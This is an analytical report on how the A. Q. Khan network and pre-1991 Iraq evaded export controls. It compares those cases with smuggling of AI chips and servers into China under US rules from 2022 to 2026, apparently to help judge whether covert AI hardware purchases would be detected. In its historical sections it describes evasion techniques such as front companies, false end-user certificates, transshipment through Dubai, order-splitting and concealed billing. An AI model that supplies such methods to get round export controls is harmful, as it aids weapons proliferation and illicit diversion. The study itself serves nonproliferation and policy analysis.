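# Lessons from clandestine nuclear procurement networks for covert AI hardware acquisition

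## Centrifuges, AI servers and the controls on selling them

From the 1970s to the early 2000s, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya bought equipment for secret uranium enrichment from private companies abroad, often in countries whose governments were trying to stop them. They bought through middlemen, foreign workshops that made parts to order, and front companies, which bought in their own name to hide the end user (whoever would finally use the goods). The largest of these operations formed around Abdul Qadeer Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment programme. Albright and Hinderstein write in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that Khan's network bought and sold nuclear weapons technology for more than two decades, and that Western governments failed to stop it despite having plenty of hints.

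Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. Large numbers have arrived there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Most public knowledge of this trade comes from indictments and press reports, many of them still untested in court. Inspectors, prosecutors and historians have had far longer to reconstruct clandestine nuclear purchases, including how long each one stayed hidden. That record may help in judging how much chip smuggling goes undetected today, and whether anyone would notice if a state secretly bought chips in breach of a future international agreement on AI. How much it helps depends on how similar the two trades are in their goods, the ways those goods reach buyers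 and the legal requirements on sellers.

### What a gas centrifuge does

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium that is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb needs roughly 90 per cent. Raising this share is called enrichment, and it is hard because the two isotopes behave alike chemically and differ in mass by only about one per cent.

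A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes using the small difference in their mass. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a cylinder spinning at very high speed inside a vacuum. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, and the machine draws off the two streams separately. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly and handles very little of it, so engineers link centrifuges in series to enrich the gas further at each stage, and run many side by side to produce a useful quantity.

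According to Albright and Hinderstein, Iran received 500 centrifuges of Pakistan's first model in the mid-1990s, which could have produced about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. At that rate, one bomb a year would have taken about 2,000 centrifuges. They report that Libya ordered 10,000 of a faster model, for a plant able to supply roughly ten weapons a year. Each centrifuge has about a hundred different components, so the order came to around a million parts.

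A buyer who needs a million precision parts cannot get them discreetly in one purchase, and has to place orders over years with specialist manufacturers. Most of these firms serve ordinary customers. Aircraft makers also need strong, light metals, food processors and glass coaters buy vacuum pumps, car factories buy precise machine tools, and many industries run motors from specialised power supplies. Goods with both civilian and weapons uses are called dual-use goods. Albright and Hinderstein note that Leybold Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment, and its sister companies were major suppliers to several secret nuclear weapons programmes before they reformed in the early 1990s. Other manufacturers did not know whom they were supplying.

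### How export controls work

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for dual-use goods. Whether a sale needs a licence generally depends on how the list classifies the item, which country it is going to, who will use it, and for what (Morrison Foerster, *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, 2026).

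The lists mostly describe goods by technical limits, such as the accuracy of a machine tool or the speed of a chip. Ordinary trade can continue below these limits. Manufacturers also know exactly how good a product they may still sell freely, which has mattered a good deal for chips.

When a sale needs a licence, the exporter names the buyer and usually submits an end-user statement, a signed declaration of who will use the goods and for what purpose, often with a promise not to pass them on. Officials may inspect the buyer before deciding. They may also make a post-shipment check, visiting the buyer's site to confirm that delivered goods are still there. Customs officers can stop and seize a suspicious shipment on its way, which is known as interdiction. But an end-user statement can be false. The workshops that made centrifuge parts for Libya sent them to Dubai under false end-user certificates,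 and the network repacked them there and sent them on. Dubai served as a point of transshipment, a stop in a third country where goods change vessel, papers or owner.

No control list is complete, so many countries add a "catch-all" rule. It requires a licence even for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the government has warned, that the item is meant for a weapons programme. US rules count deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so a seller can't escape the requirement by choosing not to ask questions. The burden of checking falls on the sales department, which sees the order long before customs officers do.

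US law also applies to goods after they leave the country. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) distinguishes an export from the United States, a "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and a transfer to a new user or use within one country. Each can need its own licence. A server sold lawfully to a company in Malaysia can become contraband a month later without any further action by the original seller. The transfer of lawfully sold goods to a forbidden end user or country is called diversion.

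### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting in London the next year to agree on common conditions of sale, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published their guidelines in 1978. These exporters became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their original list covered reactors, enrichment plants and other items made especially for nuclear use. It was called the "trigger list" because selling anything on it triggered a demand for safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material is not used for weapons.

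The Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list covered centrifuges but not the general-purpose machine tools that could make them. The group did little about that gap for more than a decade, and it held no full meeting between 1978 and 1991. Iraq bought dual-use equipment abroad during part of that period. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors found an Iraqi enrichment program far bigger than outsiders had supposed, and foreign companies had equipped much of it.

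The suppliers responded in 1992, when they met in Warsaw and adopted a second set of guidelines listing dual-use items such as machine tools, special metals, vacuum equipment and power supplies. Members agreed to license these goods and to refuse a sale where the risk of diversion to a secret nuclear programme was unacceptable. They also agreed to tell one another about refusals, so that a buyer turned away by one country could not simply try another. They added a catch-all provision in 2004, after the Khan network was exposed.

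Because the guidelines are not a treaty, each government decides how to write them into its own law and how strictly to enforce them, and states outside the group have no obligation to follow them. Albright and Hinderstein argue that the Khan network adapted to this voluntary arrangement and even benefited from it. The network placed work in Malaysia, where national controls were weak, but it also recruited suppliers inside member states. The 1992 list closed a gap in what the controls covered, but it did not settle who would check that they were followed.

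### From chip designer to end user

An AI chip is a processor built for the large amount of arithmetic that training and running AI models requires. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chips that dominate the market, but other companies manufacture them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes Nvidia's H200, for example, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Packaging companies then assemble and test the chips, and server builders such as Supermicro and Dell install them in AI servers, which are computers built around several AI chips, typically eight. Most AI chips are sold in this form. Grunewald and Aird expected smugglers to move mainly whole servers too, although these are much bulkier and heavier than bare chips.

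Large customers, such as cloud companies, order in bulk from Nvidia or a server builder, while smaller ones buy from distributors. Grunewald and Aird judged that a smuggler could either buy in bulk, getting more chips from each seller but facing stricter vetting, or spread smaller orders among several distributors.

The further servers move from the factory, the less the seller knows about where they are. A distributor may know its customer but not who buys from that customer. Even servers sold directly to a genuine data centre can later be unplugged and shipped elsewhere. In the largest case so far, US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a pass-through company that sent many of them on to China.

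Renting computing power does not require moving any hardware. A company in China, for example, can pay a data centre in Malaysia for computing time and train its model there over the internet, on chips that it could not lawfully import. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, published in April 2026, excludes such rentals because US rules generally allowed them at the time. By contrast, a state that wanted a secret stock of enriched uranium could hardly have rented someone else's centrifuges.

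### US chip controls from 2022 to late 2026

AI chips have no equivalent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The most important controls are American, and they apply to chips made in Taiwan because the US claims authority over foreign products that depend on its technology.

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued the first broad rule, which covered advanced computing, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Its chip controls applied only to products that reached both a computing performance threshold and a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, met both thresholds. Nvidia then made versions for China with slower connections, the A800 and H800. Grunewald and Aird report that Chinese technology companies ordered $5 billion worth of such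 adapted chips.

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued two more rules to "reinforce" the earlier controls. The chip rule dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. It also barred exports to third countries when the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). By 2026 the licence requirement covered about 40 countries, as well as firms anywhere with Chinese parent companies, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

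Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20, designed to fall below the new limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for the chip in April 2025. Epoch AI puts those imports at about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Washington lifted the restriction in July, and Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was far broader and would have set up worldwide licensing, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

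On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. In January 2026 a BIS rule replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow screening procedures. Chips imported into the United States on their way to China also faced a 25 per cent tariff. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

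Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing again held back. Republic World, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, but said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them. Lawful supply to China has thus depended on both governments, so an estimate of the demand for smuggled chips has to account for both governments' decisions.

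The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, targets the rental of computing power. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send chips to any data centre worldwide if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, or fewer than a hundred eight-chip servers, by a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

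The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion, with an exception for US-based companies that file reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties. It describes how the rule addresses the old problem of wilful ignorance among sellers. If a data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its checks on customers, the law presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use.

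Part of the rule seems likely to be disputed. BIS maintains that its 2023 wording, "for an entity", already covered some of these rentals, which would mean that past deals many companies thought lawful were illegal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable.

Congress may go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track where their advanced processors are and to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Such tracking needs location verification, a technical way to show where a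 chip is, for instance by timing its replies to trusted servers. Nvidia has already said it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking technology.

### The nuclear operations in dates

| Date | Operation | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | Khan | Khan returns from the Netherlands and joins Pakistan's enrichment programme |
| 1985 | Iran | Centrifuge programme begins |
| 1987 | Khan, Iran | Iran receives centrifuge assistance from the Khan network |
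| 1987 | Iraq | Iraqi-controlled company buys Matrix Churchill, a British machine-tool maker |
| August 1990 | Iraq | Invasion of Kuwait and UN embargo |
| Late 1990 | Khan, Iraq | Khan offers Iraq centrifuge and weapons help |
| 1991 | Iraq | Gulf War; IAEA inspectors uncover the enrichment programme |
| Mid-1990s | Khan, Iran | Network exports 500 centrifuges to Iran |
| August 2002 | Iran | Exile group reveals the site at Natanz |
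| October 2003 | Khan | Seizure of Libya-bound parts aboard the ship *BBC China* |
| February 2004 | Khan | Khan's arrest and confession |

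## How the Khan network bought and manufactured abroad

### Designs and supplier names from the Netherlands

Khan learned centrifuge technology in the Netherlands, where he worked until December 1975 for companies in the Dutch centrifuge programme. The programme was part of Urenco, a British, German and Dutch company that enriches uranium for power stations. According to the Acronym Institute, he took home stolen centrifuge designs and, perhaps more important, a list of 100 companies that supplied parts and materials.

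A secret Dutch government report noted in July 1979 that Khan had had access to a newer centrifuge model, then still in development. The version that parliament received in March 1980 left this out, and a radio programme made it public only in January 2005, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005).

Before Khan, governments seeking a bomb usually tried to buy complete facilities, such as plants that extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and described them as civilian. Under American pressure, exporting countries stopped selling such plants to developing countries in the mid-1970s. Khan instead bought an enrichment plant in pieces. David Albright gave this account to Congress in the hearing published as the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *A.Q. Khan's Nuclear Wal-Mart* (2007). He also recalled Khan joking to a German journalist that if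 a supplier refused him something, he asked "my friend Tom" to get it. Khan credited the speed of the work to his long stay in Europe and his knowledge of its manufacturers, and said he had working prototypes within two years.

### The British inverters

Khan's buyers needed inverters, which control a motor's speed by setting the frequency of its current. Centrifuge plants use them, as do many ordinary factories. In July 1978 Frank Allaun, a Labour member of the British Parliament, asked ministers about inverters that the German company TEAM had bought for Pakistan. According to Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W* (1978), the energy secretary, Tony Benn, replied that equipment "specially designed" for centrifuge plants had not been under export control at the time of the sale, but now was.

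Five days later Allaun asked about Emerson Industrial Controls, a manufacturer in Swindon. The trade secretary, Edmund Dell, answered that Emerson would have needed a licence only if its goods had been on the control list, according to Hansard for 26 July 1978. Emerson's goods were not on the list. Benn's new control applied to equipment designed for centrifuges, but an inverter could pass as general industrial equipment.

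Emerson refused to abandon its £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters, according to Nonproarchive's *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023), which summarises part of a Foreign Office file. Officials and others argued about whether a ban would do any good. One letter writer pointed out that inverters had many uses, that licensing them would require finding out each buyer's purpose, and that several other countries made them (*Page 159 from FCO 372113*). A refusal might only delay Pakistan. The buyer already owned similar inverters from an earlier contract, as *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* explains. It also had trained engineers and enough design information to have an ordinary electronics company build copies.

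Ministers still decided to require a licence for the inverters and to refuse this application, according to *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113*. The Foreign Office also prepared a telegram, summarised in *Page 22 from FCO 372113*, asking other governments to withhold such equipment from Pakistan. The control took effect on 9 November 1978, more than three months after Allaun's first question.

Part of the order had already shipped. An Emerson shipment left Tilbury for Pakistan in August, and officials described it as a common industrial power supply unconnected with the contract, according to *Page 9 from FCO 372113*. In July 1979 Allaun told the Commons that the shipment had proved relevant after all. Cecil Parkinson, a trade minister in the new government, replied that he could not account for a decision made under the previous one (Hansard, 9 July 1979). Two days later Allaun said that a third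 of the inverters had reached Pakistan before the ban and that the rest were finished but still in the factory. In reply, Parkinson explained the new licensing rules and did not dispute the figure (Hansard, 11 July 1979).

Emerson had refused to give up its first contract, but in 1980, after two years of publicity and a new licence requirement, it told the Department of Energy about another possible Pakistani order. It had lost money on the first contract and was willing to supply the goods, but Nonproarchive's *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023) adds that the company understood how bad the sale would look if it became known. Still, the sceptics were probably right that Britain could only cause delay. Khan later claimed that his plant at Kahuta was producing weapon-grade uranium by 1982, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

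### From buying to selling

The contacts that had equipped Pakistan could also equip other countries. Albright told the House committee that some of Khan's Western suppliers saw a chance to make more money and helped him find the new market. Khan soon also had stock to sell, because Pakistan was replacing its first centrifuge model with a better one.

Iran was the network's first customer, in 1987. It later told the IAEA that it had accepted only centrifuge designs and sample machines from Khan's offer and had turned down items for making weapon components. In *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, Albright and Hinderstein (2006) judge that the designs and sample machines alone let Iran skip many difficult research steps.

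The larger delivery to Iran in the mid-1990s went through Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had met Khan while selling air conditioners to Khan's laboratory. Tahir told Malaysian investigators that in 1994 or 1995 he sent two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran by way of Dubai. An Iranian paid about $3 million in cash, which came in two briefcases and was put in the apartment where Khan stayed on his visits. This account rests on Tahir's word, as reported in the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004).

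Khan approached Iraq in late 1990, soon after it invaded Kuwait. An Iraqi intelligence memo dated 6 October 1990 describes a meeting with a man who said he represented Khan. The man offered a weapon design, help with enrichment, and materials from Western Europe bought through a company that Khan owned in Dubai. The intelligence officers thought the motive was money. Iraq's weapons scientists suspected a trap and suggested asking for a sample, but they later told inspectors that none came. The Gulf War began about three months after the offer. UN inspectors found the memo in 1995, among papers on a farm that belonged to Saddam Hussein's son-in-law.

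Libya bought far more than Iran did. It began in 1997 with 20 assembled centrifuges of the old model and then bought 200 more. Two machines of the newer model arrived in September 2000, one of them unfit for use. Libya also ordered 10,000 of the newer centrifuges and a manufacturing centre, code-named Workshop 1001, where it could make replacements and further machines. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) repeats an anecdote from the memoirs of George Tenet, the former CIA director, in which the CIA told the Libyans it believed Khan had charged $100 million, and they replied that they had thought the price was $200 million.

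Pakistan's cast-off centrifuges could not fill an order for 10,000 new ones, so the network had the parts made outside Pakistan. Albright and Hinderstein count roughly half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, each chosen for the parts it could make. Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies. Tradefin, a South African company, built equipment for feeding gas into the centrifuges and drawing it off. It also tried and failed to make the rotors, the spinning parts, which were the hardest to produce. When Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, it had received many parts for the new model but no rotors, so it could not have completed a single centrifuge.

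### From Singapore to Libya

Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a factory in Malaysia, made about 15 per cent of the components intended for Libya, including the outer casing that surrounds each centrifuge. Police reports and company papers document nearly all of the casing's route.

SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metal company. The Malaysian police wrote that export controls did not cover this metal, so the purchase worried nobody at the factory. However, *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010), from Albright's Institute for Science and International Security, reports that one invoice included rotor tubes for the older centrifuge model, which were on dual-use lists and usually needed a licence. The rest of the metal on that invoice, including the pieces for the newer model, apparently did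 not need one.

The institute obtained hundreds of these documents, and much of what it published is ordinary business correspondence. In early March 2002, for example, the Singapore company asked a Swiss broker for a discount because about a fifth of the tubes were of poor quality. SCOPE had sent drawings of the defects. Buyers and sellers wrote to each other fairly openly, and an outsider who read a complaint about faulty tubes would not have learned much about what the tubes were for.

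SCOPE, which belonged to an oil-services group and had about 30 permanent staff, then machined the parts. Tahir had first planned to make them in Turkey, but in 2001 he offered the work to SCOPE, presenting it as an order for oil and gas components from a customer in Dubai. He sent a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner, who became a full-time consultant in April 2002 and set up the machine tools. SCOPE cut each aluminium tube into two casings.

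According to the police, Tinner took back the drawings as soon as a part was finished and erased copies from the factory's computer. He told the staff he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk from his computer and his own personnel file.

SCOPE's records list 14 types of component and four shipments to a Dubai trading company between December 2002 and August 2003. The whole order was worth about 13 million ringgit, then roughly $3.4 million. Police found a delivery note from August 2002 addressed to one Dubai company, although the goods went to another on Tinner's instructions. Tahir then arranged a second export, from Dubai to Libya. SCOPE's paperwork covered only the export to Dubai, and investigators found no SCOPE document that mentioned Libya.

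Western governments had the cargo ship *BBC China* stopped before it could deliver the last shipment. The shipment contained 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of Libya's order if each machine needed one, in wooden boxes that still had SCOPE's logo on them.

Other parts took longer routes. Metal for the centrifuge motor housing was ordered through Singapore, machined in Switzerland, sent to Turkey for the motor, and then sent through Dubai to Libya. An official in any one of these countries would have seen only a small part of the journey.

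Inspecting the goods might not have helped much either. Malaysian police showed photographs of the seized SCOPE parts to nuclear specialists at two government bodies, who found it hard to say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge. The parts could have fitted many industrial machines, and the specialists said one needed to know about the network before drawing conclusions.

### Who knew the purpose

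Tahir knew where the casings were going, and the Malaysian police allege that Tinner did too. The police concluded that SCOPE's managers did not know, but this needs some caution because they devoted much of their report to arguing that SCOPE had broken no law or treaty and that most of the people involved were Europeans. Albright and Hinderstein, who had no stake in defending SCOPE, also wrote that its owners seemed unaware of the network's activities. They added that many suppliers had little reason, from conscience or fear of punishment, to check the cover stories they heard.

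Some of the older suppliers knew what their parts were for. Several of the Europeans had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, and the police believed some of them knew the parts could be for enrichment. Johan Meyer of Tradefin admitted to South African prosecutors that he knew his equipment was for an enrichment plant.

Other suppliers worked it out along the way. *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (Perkovich, 2006) draws on the journalist Steve Coll's interviews with two men from the supply side. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa, realised two years into the work that the customers must be Middle Eastern. He was near retirement, and thought that if he went to the authorities he might lose his job and part of his pension, and look foolish if the deal turned out to be legal. Peter Griffin, a British businessman who had long supplied Pakistan, told Coll that the world was safer if everybody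 had "a big stick". Perkovich thinks greed was the main motive, but as an employee, Geiges also had little to gain by speaking up.

Tahir described the network as loose, without a rigid hierarchy, and denied that it had a head or deputy head. He had reason to play down his role, since investigators had identified him as the chief organiser and "money man" of the sales. But part of the evidence fits his description. The middlemen had met Khan at different times, some while he was in the Netherlands, and ran their own companies for their own profit. Khan controlled the designs and dealt with the customers, while Tahir handled much of the money and transport. The suppliers were contractors, and many knew nothing about the rest of the order. Anyone who uncovered SCOPE would have found a trail to Dubai but very little about the workshops in Turkey or South Africa.

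### Early warnings and the decision to wait

Western governments had suspected Khan from the start. According to the Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), the Dutch security service already knew Khan was spying for Pakistan when his colleague Frits Veerman reported him.

Ruud Lubbers, who was Dutch economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in an August 2005 radio interview that the Dutch didn't arrest Khan in 1975 or 1986 because the CIA asked them not to, according to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005). Rediff (2005) quotes his account of what the Americans said: "do not arrest that man; just let him go ahead". By his account, the agency would have Khan followed to learn more.

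Lubbers spoke thirty years after the first of these events and introduced his account of the CIA's motives with "I think". The State Department declined to comment, according to Rediff. The *New York Times* had already reported in December 2004 that the CIA twice kept the Dutch from arresting Khan, though it dated the first occasion to the late 1970s.

The Dutch tried Khan once, in 1983, when a court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison over letters asking a former colleague for details of centrifuge parts. An appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds, and the government dropped the case. According to Dawn, the judge in the first trial later asked for the files and found that they had disappeared from the court's archive.

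The United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan in April 1979 over the enrichment plant. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan eight months later, and the United States resumed aid because it needed Pakistan as a base for supporting the Afghan resistance. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* argues that in the 1980s and 1990s the United States too often put other priorities ahead of exposing Khan. When American officials did raise his activities, Pakistan usually denied them, and the Americans could not or would not show enough evidence to make Pakistan act.

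There was a reasonable case for watching Khan rather than arresting him. An arrest in 1975 would have removed one buyer and warned his suppliers. By 2000, American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network, and what it learned led to the seizure of the Libyan shipment. With physical evidence, the United States and Britain could confront Pakistan and Libya without revealing all their sources.

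Critics of leaving Khan alone point out that he made his first deal with Iran a year after the second reported request to do so. Western agencies suspected Pakistani help to Iran by the early 1990s, and international inspectors had the Iraqi memo in 1995, but the sales continued. During those years the network also put centrifuge designs on computer disks, which anyone could copy. Stop Wapenhandel accuses the Dutch authorities of letting Khan go free through laxity, and possibly on purpose.

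The critics seem to have the stronger argument, at least for the period before 2000. Watching Khan might have been worth the risk if governments had been ready to intervene when he started selling, but for years they were not. His case is also hard to use as a measure of detection. The Dutch suspected him in 1975 and the raid on his Libyan business came 28 years later, but intelligence agencies knew a good deal about him for much of that time. The delay came partly from a failure to detect particular sales and partly from a choice not to act.

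### How much the Pakistani state knew

Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004, saying that the activities had been "invariably initiated at my behest" and that his subordinates had only followed orders. Clary (2005) makes the most developed argument supporting this account in *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications*. He traces Khan's business to a part of Pakistan's own procurement network that the state no longer controlled. In passages quoted by Dawn, Clary also argues that selling the technology was too dangerous for Pakistan and brought it too little benefit, whereas Khan and his associates had money in bank accounts in Pakistan, Dubai, Switzerland and elsewhere.

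Many experts doubt that Khan acted alone. Two former American officials have said that General Mirza Aslam Beg of Pakistan threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if Washington cut off arms sales. Tahir told police that centrifuges and uranium gas for Libya had left Pakistan by air, which would have been hard to arrange without officials noticing. Albright and Hinderstein blame successive Pakistani governments for denying everything and blocking investigations, but they do not say that those governments ordered the sales.

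Khan may have acted for Pakistan's government with some customers and for himself with others. Gary Ackerman, who chaired the 2007 House hearing, said that Pakistan got missiles in return for helping North Korea, while the Libyan deal made Khan rich. Albright and Hinderstein also think the North Korean deal is the one Pakistan's government most likely knew about or approved. The evidence that Khan worked for himself is strongest for Libya. Pakistan did not let foreign investigators interview Khan after his arrest, though it passed on written questions from the IAEA, and he died in 2021.

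### The penalties

Pakistan gave Khan a conditional pardon and put him under house arrest. It detained many of his associates but had prosecuted none by mid-2007. By then, investigators had publicly named some 40 people who had worked with Khan, and only a handful were in prison, according to Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited a study of the network for the International Institute for Strategic Studies. He told the House committee that the sentences so far were too light to deter anyone.

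Fitzpatrick gave several reasons. Prosecutors often could not turn secret intelligence into evidence that a court would accept. Most countries did not treat export violations as serious crimes, and in some of the countries Khan used, his associates had broken no law. In Malaysia, for example, the police cleared SCOPE because they said the country's law did not control the parts SCOPE had made. Malaysia detained Tahir without announcing any charges.

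Prosecutors in different countries also failed to share what they knew, so some did not know about evidence that investigators elsewhere had found about their own citizens. South Africa got further than most countries. Meyer's testimony led to more arrests, and in September 2007 Geiges, his colleague Gerhard Wisser and their company reached a plea and sentence agreement, which ISIS's *Chapter 6* (2010) lists among its sources.

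Investigators told Fitzpatrick that none of the people they had identified was still in the business, though they were less sure about associates who had escaped attention. But Pakistan kept buying. An official at a major European company told Albright that he saw no change in the pace of Pakistan's illicit orders after Khan's arrest.

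## How Iraq bought through front companies before 1991

Iraq started its centrifuge programme in 1987, near the end of its war with Iran, and supplied it through the same buyers who were equipping its ammunition and missile factories. They worked largely in the open, asking for bids on whole workshops, taking sellers around Iraqi factories and negotiating contracts in Bonn. But they hid who owned the buying companies and what the equipment would make. They claimed that Iraq was rebuilding its civilian industry. A seller who didn't believe this might conclude that he was equipping a shell factory, which worried companies and governments much less than a nuclear weapons programme would have.

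Most of the detail comes from company files that investigators seized, court cases, and Iraq's later declarations to inspectors. Albright's Institute for Science and International Security compiled much of it in 2003 on a website, exportcontrols.info.

### The companies Iraq owned

Al-Arabi Trading opened in Baghdad in 1984 and looked like a private company. When foreign firms asked, its managing director denied any connection with the Iraqi government. It is unclear exactly who controlled the company, but it worked with organisations under Safa al-Habobi, head of the state arms manufacturer Nassr, and Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who ran military industry. Al-Arabi bought shares in foreign firms, sometimes through trust agreements in which a European held the shares in his own name and promised to keep the real owner secret.

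In October 1987 Al-Arabi bought a British company that became the Technology and Development Group (TDG), with Habobi in charge. TDG's managers would admit that Al-Arabi owned it, but they described Al-Arabi as a private trading firm. Anyone who checked TDG's ownership would have correctly identified Al-Arabi as the owner, but Al-Arabi was also a front company.

TDG worked much like an ordinary trading house. An Iraqi state factory sent it a request, and TDG found a foreign manufacturer, obtained a price, helped with the negotiations and took a commission, usually 5 per cent. It arranged hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of purchases before August 1990. Khan told an Egyptian newspaper in 1999 that his front companies charged 15 to 25 per cent for the same kind of service. Iraq owned TDG, which may explain part of the difference.

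TDG also bought manufacturers. On 23 October 1987 its subsidiary TMG Engineering took over a nearly bankrupt machine-tool maker in Coventry, which soon traded as Matrix Churchill. According to exportcontrols.info's *Matrix Churchill Group*, the company's managers knew that Iraq controlled it but presented the new owners as a group of European and Middle Eastern investors. Four directors, including the managing director, Paul Henderson, held 11 per cent of TMG. By 1989 annual turnover had reached about £40 million, more than £10 million of it from Iraq.

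Matrix Churchill's managers knew that Habobi was buying for Iraq's arms industry, and they gave the licensing office a false story themselves. Normally the buyer has to convince the manufacturer of such a story, and the manufacturer then repeats it to the office in good faith. The company's machine tools were dual-use goods, which were under weak export controls at the time. It also made products that were harder to explain, including more than 600 centrifuge components that it produced in its own workshops in 1989 and early 1990 from drawings that Iraq supplied.

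The purchase also gave Iraq a buying office in the United States. TMG acquired Matrix Churchill's American sales company in Ohio on the same day and added a procurement department that December. By 1990 this department had handled more than 180 inquiries from TDG and Iraqi establishments, for commissions of 2 to 7 per cent. An American supplier who took such an order was dealing with a company in Ohio. Most of the goods seem to have had a civilian purpose, but a few appear to have been for missiles. US prosecutors later decided they could not prove any breach of export law.

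In July 1989 Habobi told staff in Baghdad not to send the Ohio office the bills from military customers. He told them to send the American accountants a summary sheet of the amounts instead, because a translation of the bills might cause "a few problems" with the tax authorities. An auditor who insisted on seeing the original bills could have identified the customers without knowing anything about machine tools.

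### The Atlanta loans

Despite its oil, Iraq had debts by 1988 that some experts put at $60 billion, and many bankers expected a shortage of credit to end its buying. Iraq got the money from the Atlanta branch of Banca Nazionale del Lavoro (BNL), an Italian state-owned bank. BNL's headquarters in Rome had limited the branch to $100 million in farm loans to Iraq and $50 million in fully secured loans to Iraq's central bank.

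BNL's Atlanta branch began lending for American farm goods in 1985 and had lent more than $2 billion for them by 1989. According to exportcontrols.info's *BNL*, it also signed four agreements between February 1988 and April 1989 to lend Iraq $2.16 billion for industrial purchases. BNL could borrow cheaply because the Italian government backed it, so the branch could offer Iraq low interest rates and generous terms.

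The industrial money reached suppliers in two ways. About $800 million went directly to exporters through letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a seller who presents agreed documents, such as shipping papers. These left the bank with a description of the goods. Another $800 million went into Iraqi accounts in the United States, from which Iraq could send it anywhere. The only paperwork for such a payment might be a fax from TDG in London listing companies and the amounts it owed them. The branch kept these transfers off its books and falsified records to hide them from Rome and from American regulators, and senior staff in Atlanta took kickbacks.

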